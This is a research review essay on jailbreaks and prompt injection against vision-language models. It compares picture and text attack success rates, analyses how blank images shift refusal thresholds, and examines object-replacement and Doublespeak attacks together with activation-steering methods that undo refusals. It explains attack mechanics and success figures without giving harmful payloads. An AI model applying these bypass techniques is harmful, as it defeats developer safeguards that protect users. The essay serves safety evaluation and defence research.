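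Research on prompt injection shows that the gap between a model's failure rates with text and with images depends heavily on how it handles text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) tested instructions that an outsider had planted in a document, which was supplied as either text or an image. When the document was an image, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku never obeyed planted instructions to add something to an answer or change its format. With text, GPT-5-nano obeyed more than 72% of the time and Haiku less than 6%. GPT-5-nano therefore had a much larger gap, although the two models were equally safe with images. A model can have a small gap because it is safe in both forms or because it is unsafe in both.

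Results for one kind of instruction may not hold for others. In the same test, Qwen resisted most planted instructions of those two kinds in images, but it usually obeyed instructions to replace its answer with a set phrase.

### Do newer models still show a difference?

Human graders have compared two generations of four model families on the same 726 prompts. Professional red teamers, who look for weaknesses in AI systems, wrote 363 prompts with pictures and a text-only equivalent for each. The graders rated how harmful the answers were on a five-point scale. A prompt counted as a success if the answer contained any harmful content, even if it gave no real help with a harmful task.

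| Newer model | With pictures (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen Omni | 35 | 33 |

None of the four newer models was clearly more vulnerable to requests in pictures than to requests in text. Three were about equally vulnerable to both, and Pixtral Large was more vulnerable to text.

The change from one generation to the next is harder to establish, because the published figures for the older models conflict. For GPT-4o, one set gives success rates of 6.7% with pictures and 4.3% with text, and another gives 9% and 30%. Both sets imply that GPT-5 was much more vulnerable than GPT-4o to picture prompts. The first implies that it was also much more vulnerable to text prompts, but the second implies that it was slightly less vulnerable to them. For Claude, both sets show that the newer model was more vulnerable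 to prompts of either kind.

These pairs are also a weak test of whether harmful content is harder to detect in a picture. In 211 of the 363, the picture was harmless and the harmful words were typed in both versions. Only the other 152 moved the harmful part into the image, as printed words or as what the picture showed. A weakness confined to those 152 could easily go unnoticed in the average for all the pairs. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a gap measured on one model will last, because a new version can change how well a developer's safeguards work on pictures, text or both.

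### Which version of the claim holds up?

Safeguards that work on text sometimes fail on pictures, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the code, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the replacement attacks and for LLaVA-CoT with printed requests. Azulay and colleagues' project page makes this claim, which fits the evidence much better than the broader claim that pictures are generally less well guarded than text. Their own comparisons come out even, and typed requests succeeded more often in the largest matched test.

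Even in those cases, the explanation that safety training contained too few pictures is a guess for commercial models, because their developers disclose little about that training. The same difference in success rates could appear if a model had seen plenty of pictures in safety training but learned less from them. The explanation also does not easily account for models that are safer when a request is printed in an image. Those models may have had more safety training on such images than outsiders assume, or they may be less likely to follow instructions in a picture.

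For a developer, the uncertainty about causes matters less than the fact that a model's results on one form of an attack don't predict its results on the other. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro only with typed requests would have made object replacement look much less dangerous than it was, and testing Claude Haiku 4.5 only with picture riddles would have missed its serious weakness to typed ones. A safety test needs both versions of each attack, and the developer has to repeat it for every new model.

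## Does the content of the picture matter, or the mere presence of one?

When researchers compare an edited tennis photograph with a typed sentence, two things change at once. The clue to the missing racket moves from text into a picture, and the model receives a picture where before it had none. If the mere presence of a picture makes a model more or less likely to refuse, researchers would wrongly attribute that effect to the edited scene.

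The simplest check is to attach a picture that shows nothing. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested blank and noisy pictures, but only with harmful requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as one about inventing an online persona for a prank. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white picture, and none of the requests mentioned a picture. They tested 17 open models, five of which can run with or without written reasoning, for a total of 22 settings.

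### Separating the threshold from the judgement

Suppose again that rackets are a forbidden subject, so a model should refuse to explain how to restring a racket but answer the same question about a guitar. Suppose also that the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a refusal threshold. Racket questions score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap.

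If the model starts refusing more questions about rackets, it may have become better at telling rackets from guitars. Or it may just refuse more readily, in which case it will also refuse more questions about guitars. A test that contains only harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, separates them with two numbers. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Then

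d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The value d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c is the threshold for refusing. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds of request.

Take Qwen3-VL-2B. With text alone it refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, so z(H) is 1.29, z(F) is −0.25 and c is −(1.29 − 0.25)/2 = −0.52. With the white picture, the rates rose to 96.8% and 74.1%. That makes z(H) 1.85, z(F) 0.65 and c −1.25, a shift of 0.73 towards refusing. The "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5 went the other way:

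| Model and input | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text only | 90.1 | 40.0 | 1.5 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, white picture | 96.8 | 74.1 | 1.2 | −1.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, text only | 61.8 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, white picture | 29.3 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

LLaVA distinguished harmful from harmless requests exactly as well as before, but it refused far fewer of both. If only harmful requests had been tested, LLaVA would have appeared no longer able to recognize harm.

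In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured the same two numbers for 13 models while changing the developer's instructions. The average threshold, c, was 0.30 with instructions to refuse dangerous requests and 0.55 with instructions to answer directly, a gap of 0.25. The white picture moved the threshold by 0.42 on average, in one direction or the other. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ, but an empty picture seems to shift the threshold about as much as an instruction to be careful.

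### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, and in each of these they rose or fell together, as expected if the threshold had shifted. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers, and every shift that was clear under both judges went in the same direction under each.

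Besides shifting the threshold, the picture clearly lowered d′ in eight settings and raised it in three. It made Pixtral-12B worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model refused 48.2% of the harmful requests without the picture and 23.8% with it, while its refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 4%.

Nobody has explained why some models become stricter and others looser. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with reasoning on, although the weights are the same in both modes. Reasoning can't be the general explanation, because MiMo-VL became looser in both modes and the reasoning version of Kimi-VL became stricter.

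Training is a more likely explanation. LLaVA-1.5 also has a "Mixed" version, trained with added safety examples that include pictures, and the white picture made that version stricter by 0.48. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that models trained on such examples often refuse harmless questions that come with harmless pictures. Perhaps they learn to treat any picture as a reason for caution. This is a guess based on one pair of models, and it doesn't explain why the picture made other models less strict.

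### Photographs and filler text

To check whether the models were reacting to the oddness of a blank white picture, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one everyday photograph, and again with twenty different ones. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the white picture correlated at 0.97 with those from the single photograph and at 0.93 with those from the twenty photographs. Changing the size or number of blank pictures never reversed a clear shift.

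A picture also makes the input longer, by hundreds or thousands of tokens. To test whether length explained the shifts, the team replaced the picture with neutral filler text of the same length. They have results for 15 of the settings that showed a clear shift. The filler had a much weaker effect than the picture in nine of these and the opposite effect in two. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the picture did or farther, so length alone could explain those shifts.

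A language model processes its input from left to right, so when the picture comes after the request, the model encodes the request exactly as it would without a picture. Refusals still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the picture must have acted at a later step, closer to the decision to refuse or answer.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the white picture raised refusals from 46 to 82 out of 100 harmless requests. When the researchers stopped every later position from using the picture's tokens, refusals fell to 55. They then took the average change the picture makes to the model's internal state and added it while the model processed requests without a picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, whereas a random change of the same size did not raise them.

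The researchers also looked at the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. In three of five models, the picture had already shifted the activations along this direction before the answer began. In the other two, refusals changed without this shift, so the picture probably affects refusals through different mechanisms in different models.

These results cover only open models and requests from a single source. They also measure how often models refuse, not how harmful their answers are. A model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer, so the drop in LLaVA's refusal rate from 61.8% to 29.3% is an upper limit on what an attacker would gain.

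### The case that the text decides

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, writing that whether a model refuses "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested ten open models with no picture and with seven kinds of picture. For openly harmful requests, a blank picture changed the refusal rate by between −7.4 and +10.0 points, with an average change of almost exactly zero.

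The researchers also searched the models for neurons that cause refusals. Using harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons, and suppressing these lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points. The same search using harmful pictures found at most nine per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect on new requests.

Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues started with 992 harmful requests and kept the 472 that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text. These requests lie far above the bar for refusal, so moving it a little makes hardly any difference. A shift of 0.5 towards answering lowers a refusal rate of 97% to about 92%, but it lowers a rate of 60% to about 40%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their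 conclusion applies only to requests that models refuse reliably, and for those it is largely right.

The finding about neurons suggests that refusals depend mainly on one small set of neurons. This is also compatible with the blank-image study, because a picture could still affect how easily those neurons trigger a refusal.

The same study has good evidence that the content of a picture matters. These are the averages over its ten models:

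| Picture | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 92.6 |
| Blank | 4.6 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary photograph | 13.9 | 95.0 |
| Harmful scene | 18.0 | 90.9 |
| Harmful request in print | 29.2 | 89.4 |

Models refused slightly more harmless requests and slightly fewer harmful ones when shown a harmful scene instead of an ordinary photograph. The harmful scene apparently made it harder for them to tell the two kinds of request apart, since a change in refusal threshold alone would have moved both rates in the same direction. The effect was fairly consistent, with refusals of harmful requests falling in nine of the ten models and staying level in the tenth.

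The results for ordinary photographs are harder to reconcile with the blank-image study, where photographs had much the same effect as a white picture. Here, all ten models refused more harmless requests with a photograph than with a blank image. This may be because a random photograph beside an everyday question is confusing. A model may reply that the picture doesn't contain the answer, and a judge may grade that reply as a refusal.

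### Does a meaningful picture add more than a blank one?

*MMJailBench* has the most detailed comparison of picture contents. Wang and colleagues kept the harmful requests and their framing the same and changed what the picture showed. The table gives the increase in attack success compared with no picture.

| Picture | Increase (points) |
|---|---|
| Authorization document | 12.96 |
| Identity credential | 10.47 |
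| Task scenario | 10.10 |
| Professional role | 8.83 |
| Dangerous scene | 8.45 |
| Blank | 2.19 |
| Noise | 0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 0.72 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from what a picture means and not from its presence. The gap between meaningful and meaningless pictures is large enough to support the claim that meaning matters. The claim that a picture's mere presence adds no danger is doubtful, because an average can hide large shifts in opposite directions.

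In the blank-image study, the threshold shifts across 22 settings nearly cancel, averaging about −0.01. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 2.7 points on average, but the change in individual settings ranged from a fall of 32.5 points to a rise of 18.2. An average effect of 2.19 points for a blank picture could come from models that barely react to it or from models that react strongly in both directions.

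The comparison also covers fewer models than the 16 that *MMJailBench* tested. The success rates for the five meaningful pictures match the averages of just four models: Step3-VL-10B, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the authorization document, for example, attacks on these four succeeded 55.82%, 53.43%, 71.63% and 10.02% of the time, which averages to the 47.73% given in the comparison.

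At least one of the four models, Claude, seems to differ from the rest. Wang and colleagues mention in an appendix that attacks on it did relatively well with no picture. If a dangerous scene did not help against Claude, the other three must have become more vulnerable by at least 11 points on average to produce the overall increase of 8.45 points. Gemma 3 12B may also have lowered the average for the blank picture, because in the blank-image study a white picture raised its refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5%.

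The choice of models also affects the ranking. The authorization document led the dangerous scene by 4.5 points on these four models, but by only about 1.4 points (46.7% against 45.3%) on all 16, and it did better on only nine of the 16. The evidence that signs of authority are especially effective is therefore much weaker than it looks from these four models alone.

The baseline may have a further problem. Each success rate combines equal numbers of typed and printed instructions. If that also holds for the condition with no picture, half of those inputs still contained an image of the printed instruction. The comparison would then understate the effect of an image being present, since the baseline already included some of that effect.

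### The part of a picture's effect that is linked to jailbreaks

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) separated content from presence more directly in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* by measuring what each picture does inside the model, mainly using LLaVA-1.5-7B. They kept the typed requests openly harmful, so the model didn't need the picture to know what the user wanted.

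Let h(picture, text) be the model's internal state just before it answers, and h(text) the state for the same request without a picture. The picture's total effect is the difference,

Δh = h(picture, text) − h(text).

Much of that difference has nothing to do with safety, since the model also has to represent the court, the net and the ball. To find the relevant part, the researchers averaged the states for requests that the model refused and the states for those it answered harmfully. The arrow from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1, is the jailbreak direction d. The jailbreak-related shift is then

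s = Δh · d,

which is how far the picture pushed the model along that arrow.

The shift was larger when the attack succeeded than when the model refused, and close to zero for ordinary harmless questions with pictures. The difference between successful and refused attacks partly follows from the method, because the researchers used successful attacks to define the direction. Stronger evidence is that a direction calculated from one set of requests also worked on others, and that directions from three different sets were similar.

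Two further tests show that, at least on LLaVA, the content of the picture matters as well as its presence. In one, the researchers started with pure noise and gradually reduced it to reveal harmful pictures. As more of the scene became visible, the shift grew and the attacks succeeded more often. In the other, they ranked five pictures for each request by how closely each matched the request's text. Closer matches also produced larger shifts and more successful attacks.

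A further experiment tested whether a shift along the jailbreak direction causes the model to comply. Pushing the model's state in that direction made it answer 68–80% of harmful requests it had previously refused, while a random push of the same size worked on at most 1.6%. One defence is based on removing this shift.

Wei and colleagues believe that the model detects the harm but fails to act on it. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) argues instead that a picture shifts the model's internal state towards the "safe" side, so that the model treats the request as less harmful than it is. Wei and colleagues point out that jailbroken answers often contain safety warnings. But the phrases they count as warnings include "please note that" and "it is essential to", which would also appear in harmless instructions. Their stronger evidence is that the model's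 internal states for requests it answered harmfully differ from those for harmless requests.

Signal detection analysis can't distinguish between a picture making every request look less suspicious by the same amount and a picture raising the model's threshold for refusing, because refusals fall identically in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether a picture changes the model's judgement of harm.

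Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared how harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures changed the internal state of five open models, at three depths in each. Both kinds moved the state in nearly the same direction every time, with a similarity of at least 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the jailbreak pictures moved it further. Adding a picture may therefore move the state in much the same direction whatever the picture shows, but by an amount that depends on its content.

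That would fit most of the results so far, but Yin and colleagues tested only requests that the models had refused as text, so their results can't show whether a picture ever makes a model stricter. Their refusal rates also depend heavily on how refusals are detected. A search for standard refusal phrases found refusals in 11–32% of answers with pictures, while a language model acting as judge found them in 81–95%. Many of the answers that seemed to comply may have been refusals in unusual words.

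The study by Wei and colleagues has a similar gap. It covers only pictures that make a model less strict, so it doesn't explain why a white picture makes Qwen3-VL-8B stricter. On that model, even pictures of harmful scenes with harmful words printed on them led to jailbreak success rates of only 2–7%.

### What this means for tests of altered pictures

Testing the effect of an altered picture requires a comparison that uses the same typed text and a picture that carries no clue. Azulay and colleagues' typed control for object replacement had no picture. In the blank-image study, adding an empty picture lowered refusals of harmful requests by as much as 32.5 points in one setting and about 24 in two others. Some of the 27-point gap on Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore come from the presence of a picture rather than from the edited scene. No blank-picture test on that model seems to have been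 published, so how much is unknown.

Qwen3-VL-32B appears in both studies, which allows a rough check. It refused far less often with object replacement than with typed sentences. Adding the white picture hardly changed its refusal rate on harmful requests, which was 97.1% without the picture and 97.9% with it. The upload alone therefore probably doesn't explain why refusals fell with object replacement.

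In the study by Li and colleagues, a blank picture and a detailed photograph affected harmless requests so differently that a blank picture is not a sufficient control for a photograph. An unrelated photograph of similar complexity would be a better control. Replacing the tennis scene with a photograph of a kitchen, while leaving the typed question unchanged, would still give the model a picture and a puzzle but no clue to the racket. The difference between the results with the two photographs would be a fair estimate of what the tennis scene contributes.

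The test needs matched harmless requests to reveal over-refusal, and these would also let researchers calculate d′ and c in addition to a success rate. Some of the requests need to be ones that the model refuses only part of the time, because a set that it nearly always refuses will hide a shift in the threshold. The results need to be reported separately for each model, because an average over 22 settings in the blank-image study would have shown no effect.

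## What do the failures show about how models connect pictures to concepts?

When someone replaces a tennis player's racket with a banana in a picture and asks about the missing object, X, a model that must not discuss rackets needs four steps to refuse for the right reason. It has to recognize the player, the court and the banana, infer that X is a racket, judge that it should decline requests about rackets, and then refuse.

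The grades in the tests by Azulay and colleagues narrow down which step failed. Under object replacement, the Qwen models mostly misunderstood the request, so they failed at seeing the image or inferring the subject. When they gave full help, they must have inferred the subject, so they failed later, at judging the request or refusing it.

The grades don't show whether the model failed to detect that the request was harmful or detected the harm and answered anyway. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal state, mostly with two tools.

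### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A transformer updates its word and picture vectors in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. It normally turns only the last layer's vectors into words. It does this by multiplying each vector by a table of weights, which gives a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary.

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this final step to earlier layers. If h is the vector at some layer, and W and b are the weights that the model uses for its output, the lens computes

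z = W · h + b

and lists the highest-scoring words, as if the model had stopped there. Suppose that "racket" scores 5 at a middle layer and "banana" scores 3. The lens then gives "racket" e⁵⁻³ ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "banana". Repeating this at every layer shows roughly where in the network each word gains or loses ground.

The results are noisy because training shapes only the last layer's vectors to be read this way. Yona and colleagues found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that the lens revealed a hidden meaning in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but failed on one with 8 billion, where it mostly returned unrelated fragments. A concept may therefore be present even when the lens doesn't show it. When the lens does return "racket", this shows that a vector resembles the one for that word, but not that the model uses this information when it answers.

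### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that makes it refuse. They gave 13 open text models 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, averaged the states for each set, and took the difference:

r = average state (harmful) − average state (harmless).

They calculated this direction for every layer and for several positions at the end of the input, then kept the version that controlled refusals best, r. When they added r to a model's state, the model refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they removed r, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. These results are causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, at least in text models.

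Researchers can also use r for measurement. The refusal signal for an input is the cosine similarity between the model's state h and r,

s = (h · r) / (|h| |r|),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusals, even if it does little to explain why a model refuses.

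The method also works on vision-language models. Yin and colleagues added refusal directions at three depths in each of five models. In 13 of the 15 tests, this increased refusals more than adding a random vector of the same size did. The count was 11 after correcting for the number of tests.

A model's refusal signal is harder to measure when the input includes a picture. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated refusal directions from text alone and applied them to requests to describe pictures. Harmless pictures matched the direction almost as closely as harmful ones. At one layer of Gemma 3, amplifying the part of the model's internal state that lay along the direction made the model refuse to describe 96.4% of the harmless pictures. Harmful and harmless pictures separated properly only after the researchers subtracted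 the average state for plain images in random colours, which removed what all pictures have in common.

Some of the signal from a picture comes from the mere presence of a picture, as Zhang and colleagues also found with a white image. Unless this effect is corrected for, the signal can't be compared directly with one from text.

### When a zebra means a cake

Object replacement developed from a text-only attack called Doublespeak, which Yona and colleagues described in December 2025. Doublespeak replaces a harmful word with a harmless one in several sentences and then in the request itself. The surrounding sentences give the harmless word its new meaning, as the tennis court does for the banana.

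In a harmless example from their paper, someone gave ChatGPT sentences about people baking, slicing and decorating a zebra, then asked how to make one. ChatGPT gave a recipe for a cake with zebra stripes, so "zebra" may have kept some of its usual meaning.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see at which layers of Llama-3-8B the substitute word's meaning changes. They copied the model's state for the word at one layer into an unrelated prompt, where the model's task was to repeat a word, and checked which word it produced. On average over 29 harmful requests, states from the early layers mostly produced the harmless word, while states from later layers increasingly produced the harmful word it had replaced.

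The method of Arditi and colleagues controlled refusals best at layer 12 of this model's 32, where the harmless meaning still dominated. Yona and colleagues therefore suspect that the model checks the word before its meaning has changed. They compare this to a software bug in which something, such as a file, changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. A push at layer 12 affects refusals most, but the model may decide whether to refuse at a different layer. An early push may work well because many later layers build on it. The attack had also succeeded on all 29 requests, and the paper has no comparison with requests that the model refused. If the meaning changed just as late in those, timing couldn't explain why some attacks work.

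Two other studies of text models give the idea some support. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compared 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and found that the decision to refuse formed mainly in intermediate layers, at the words right after the harmful one. *HARC* (2026) measured a direction for harmfulness and a direction for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. If a harmful meaning emerges late, the model might therefore represent it as harmful in layers where harmfulness has little connection to refusal.

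The attack also requires a model that can follow the substitution. Yona and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The smallest tended to take the substitute word literally, and this failure to infer the intended meaning incidentally kept them safe.

### What a model registers in an altered picture

Azulay and colleagues looked for the same change of meaning in pictures. They used the logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 pictures of dangerous objects and 20 altered copies in which a harmless object replaced the dangerous one. They asked the model to name the object in one word and compared the scores of a few harmless and a few dangerous words at each layer.

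With the original pictures, neither the harmless nor the dangerous words stood out in the early layers, but the dangerous words were well ahead in later ones. With the altered pictures, the harmless words grew stronger in the early and middle layers, then fell sharply while the dangerous words stayed high. The harmless words recovered only at the last layer. For the tennis photograph, the equivalent would be a model that first detects a banana, then shifts towards "racket" and finally answers "banana".

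The researchers also applied the lens to the picture tokens to map where in the picture each word scores highly. High scores for harmless words clustered on the replaced object, often following its outline, while those for dangerous words spread to the parts of the scene that hinted at danger. This pattern fits the naming tests by Merlo and colleagues, in which models relied on an object's surroundings as well as the object. The maps are also the most direct evidence so far that a model can register both the banana and the racket from one altered picture.

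It is less clear whether the model had worked out what was missing. The altered pictures kept other items that usually accompany the dangerous object, just as the tennis photograph keeps the ball and the net. "Racket" could score highly there because the model generally associates it with tennis. A photograph of the same court with nobody playing would be a useful control. If "racket" scored just as highly in that picture, the lens would be detecting this association rather than a conclusion about what the player should be holding.

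The task, naming an object, was also harmless, so these results don't show what happens inside the model when an attack disguises a harmful request.

### The refusal signal in altered pictures

To study refusal, Azulay and colleagues switched to the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. They calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then measured the refusal signal at the end of the input for four kinds of request. In the late layers, where the signal normally peaks, it was strongest for harmful text, moderate for openly harmful pictures, and much weaker for both object replacement and the typed sentences used as its control.

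They conclude that replacing the object "effectively shuts down the refusal mechanism", but the data don't support a claim that strong. The signal was also weak for the typed sentences, so the effect isn't specific to pictures. It seems to come from hiding the subject, whether in a picture or in text.

The average probably also includes many requests that the model didn't understand. It misunderstood most object-replacement requests, and a model that thinks a question is about bananas has no reason to prepare a refusal. Grouping the measurements by the grade of the answer would show whether the signal was also weak when the model understood the request and helped. Only those cases could show that the failure was in judging the request or refusing it.

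Azulay and colleagues don't describe any correction for what all pictures have in common, so their comparison between harmful text and harmful pictures has the problem that D'Incà and colleagues identified. Their comparison between openly harmful and altered pictures is more reliable because both sides include pictures.

All of the picture evidence is correlational. Azulay and colleagues measured the word scores and the refusal signal but didn't alter either to see whether the answers would change, and they describe the work as preliminary. Both models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, and they used each tool on only one of them, so the results can't show whether the hidden meaning emerges before or after the refusal signal in the same model.

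### Why might an inferred subject not trigger a refusal?

The two papers suggest three explanations. One is that the model decides whether to refuse before it has worked out what X is. The failure would then be in judging the request, which the model has only partly interpreted. If this is right, "racket" should become prominent only after the layers that determine refusal, and the model should refuse more often when the meaning emerges early.

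Azulay and colleagues favour this explanation in their main text, but their measurements fit it poorly. The refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B normally peaks in late layers, and results from the smaller model suggest that the dangerous meaning is already prominent by then. D'Incà and colleagues found that amplifying the refusal direction worked best at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B, near the middle of the network, but at layer 31 in Gemma 3, close to the end. A check that happens too early might therefore explain failures in Qwen3-VL-8B, but is unlikely to explain those in Gemma 3.

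Timing could explain why the model starts to answer, but not why it continues. In the published examples of successful replacement attacks, the model names the hidden subject before it helps. Once "racket" is part of the answer, the model processes it as ordinary text from the first layer onwards, so even an early check could still detect it. A more likely reason the model continues is the tendency Tang and colleagues described, for an answer to keep going in the direction it started.

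Another possibility is that the model has learned to refuse when danger is explicit but not when it must be inferred. It may infer that X is a racket, yet refuse only if the text names a racket or the picture shows one. This would also be a failure of judgment, since the model doesn't treat the inference as a sign of danger. If this explanation is right, the model should help no matter how early or clearly it identifies the subject.

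Azulay and colleagues lean towards this view in an appendix, which describes refusal as "gated by perceived harmful content in the visual input". The view fits the behaviour of the Qwen models, which usually complied with object-replacement requests they understood. Such behaviour would also naturally result from safety training in which most examples state the subject openly. The view may not apply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused most replacement requests, unless it refused them only because of their odd form.

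The remaining explanation, which Yona and colleagues offer as an alternative to timing, is that the model's representation of X mixes the two meanings, with enough of the racket to guide an answer but enough of the banana to keep the request below the refusal threshold. The failure would then lie between judging and refusing, because the model detects some danger but too little to act on. If so, refusals should rise gradually as the hidden meaning gets stronger.

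Some results from Doublespeak fit this prediction. The larger Gemma models refused more often as the number of sentences supporting the new meaning grew. But this could also be because the extra sentences made the new meaning emerge at an earlier layer, as the timing explanation requires, or made the disguise more obvious. The striped cake also looks like a mixture of two meanings, although zebra cake is a real recipe that the model could have known.

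### An experiment that could separate them

The explanations predict different results if researchers changed how the model represents the hidden meaning. Researchers could make the meaning available at earlier layers without strengthening it, or strengthen it without changing the layers where it appears. The table gives the expected effect of each change on refusals.

| Explanation | Meaning available earlier | Meaning stronger at the same layers |
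|---|---|---|
| The check comes too early | More refusals | Little change |
| Only visible danger counts | Little change | Little change |
| The meaning is too mixed | Little change | More refusals |

The test would have to use one model and only requests that the model had understood. It wouldn't need dangerous material, because researchers could train a copy of a model to refuse questions about rackets and run the experiment with tennis photographs. Nobody appears to have published such a test for altered pictures. More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case both changes would raise refusals.

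A similar experiment on ordinary knowledge shows that the approach can work. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about things in photographs, such as which country a glacier is in. They counted only cases where the model had correctly identified the thing, then asked the underlying language model the same questions with the name typed out. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate with pictures than their language models were with text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% correctly, compared with 30% for its language model.

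Some models seem to lose accuracy because they recognize the pictured object too late in their processing. Language models retrieve facts about a name partly in their early layers. In three LLaVA models, simple classifiers trained on the internal states could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle layers on, after that early retrieval. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, the classifiers could identify it from the start.

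To test whether this was the cause, the researchers took the language model's early-layer output for the typed name and inserted it into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted it at random positions. The timing explanation is much better supported here than for refusals, because changing the internal state improved the answers.

When they copied the vision-language model's own later states back into its earlier layers, they recovered only 13%, slightly less than with random positions. Early layers may not be able to use information in the form that later layers produce. So if the same method failed to restore refusals, that would not rule out the timing explanation.

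The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes timing a somewhat less likely explanation for the newer Qwen3-VL models' failures, if those models also recognize objects early. But the classifiers detected objects that the pictures showed, and inferring a missing racket from a court and a swing may well take more layers than recognizing a visible one.

Letting the models reason in writing before they answered also helped. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictures from 28% to 43%, above the 35% that its language model reached with written reasoning. Writing the name down probably gives the model a second chance to use it, starting from the first layer. If the timing explanation is correct for refusals, written reasoning should also make refusals more likely.

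### When the picture and the text are both harmless

In a replacement attack, the user tells the model that something is hidden, but other requests are dangerous only because of a combination that the model has to detect without being told. A photograph of a dog and the question "Can he share my chocolate?" are each harmless, but together they call for a warning because chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

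An early benchmark for such combinations, SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output"), has 167 examples. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, built a larger one with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. People labelled the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. The models then had to assign the same labels.

The models were right about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20–55% of the time when the combination alone was unsafe. Random guessing among three labels would give 33%, so the weakest results were worse than chance. Some of the wrong answers may have been "borderline", which would show that the model had detected part of the problem.

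This test involved only labelling, so the errors must come from seeing, inferring or judging, not from a reluctance to refuse. Palaskar and colleagues argue that seeing is often not the problem, because in 34% of the errors on combinations the model had labelled the picture and the text correctly when given each separately. That is reasonable evidence, but a correct label doesn't prove that the model saw the relevant detail, since it could label the photograph safe without noticing the dog.

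The models' labels for the picture and text together agreed more closely with their labels for the text alone than with their labels for the picture alone. The models seem to give the picture too little weight, which is consistent with developers having first trained the models' safety judgement on text.

Some models did better when asked to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together. GPT-4o's score rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3 to 51.4, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The three stronger models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B apparently had some relevant information that they weren't using, while the others needed better inference or judgement.

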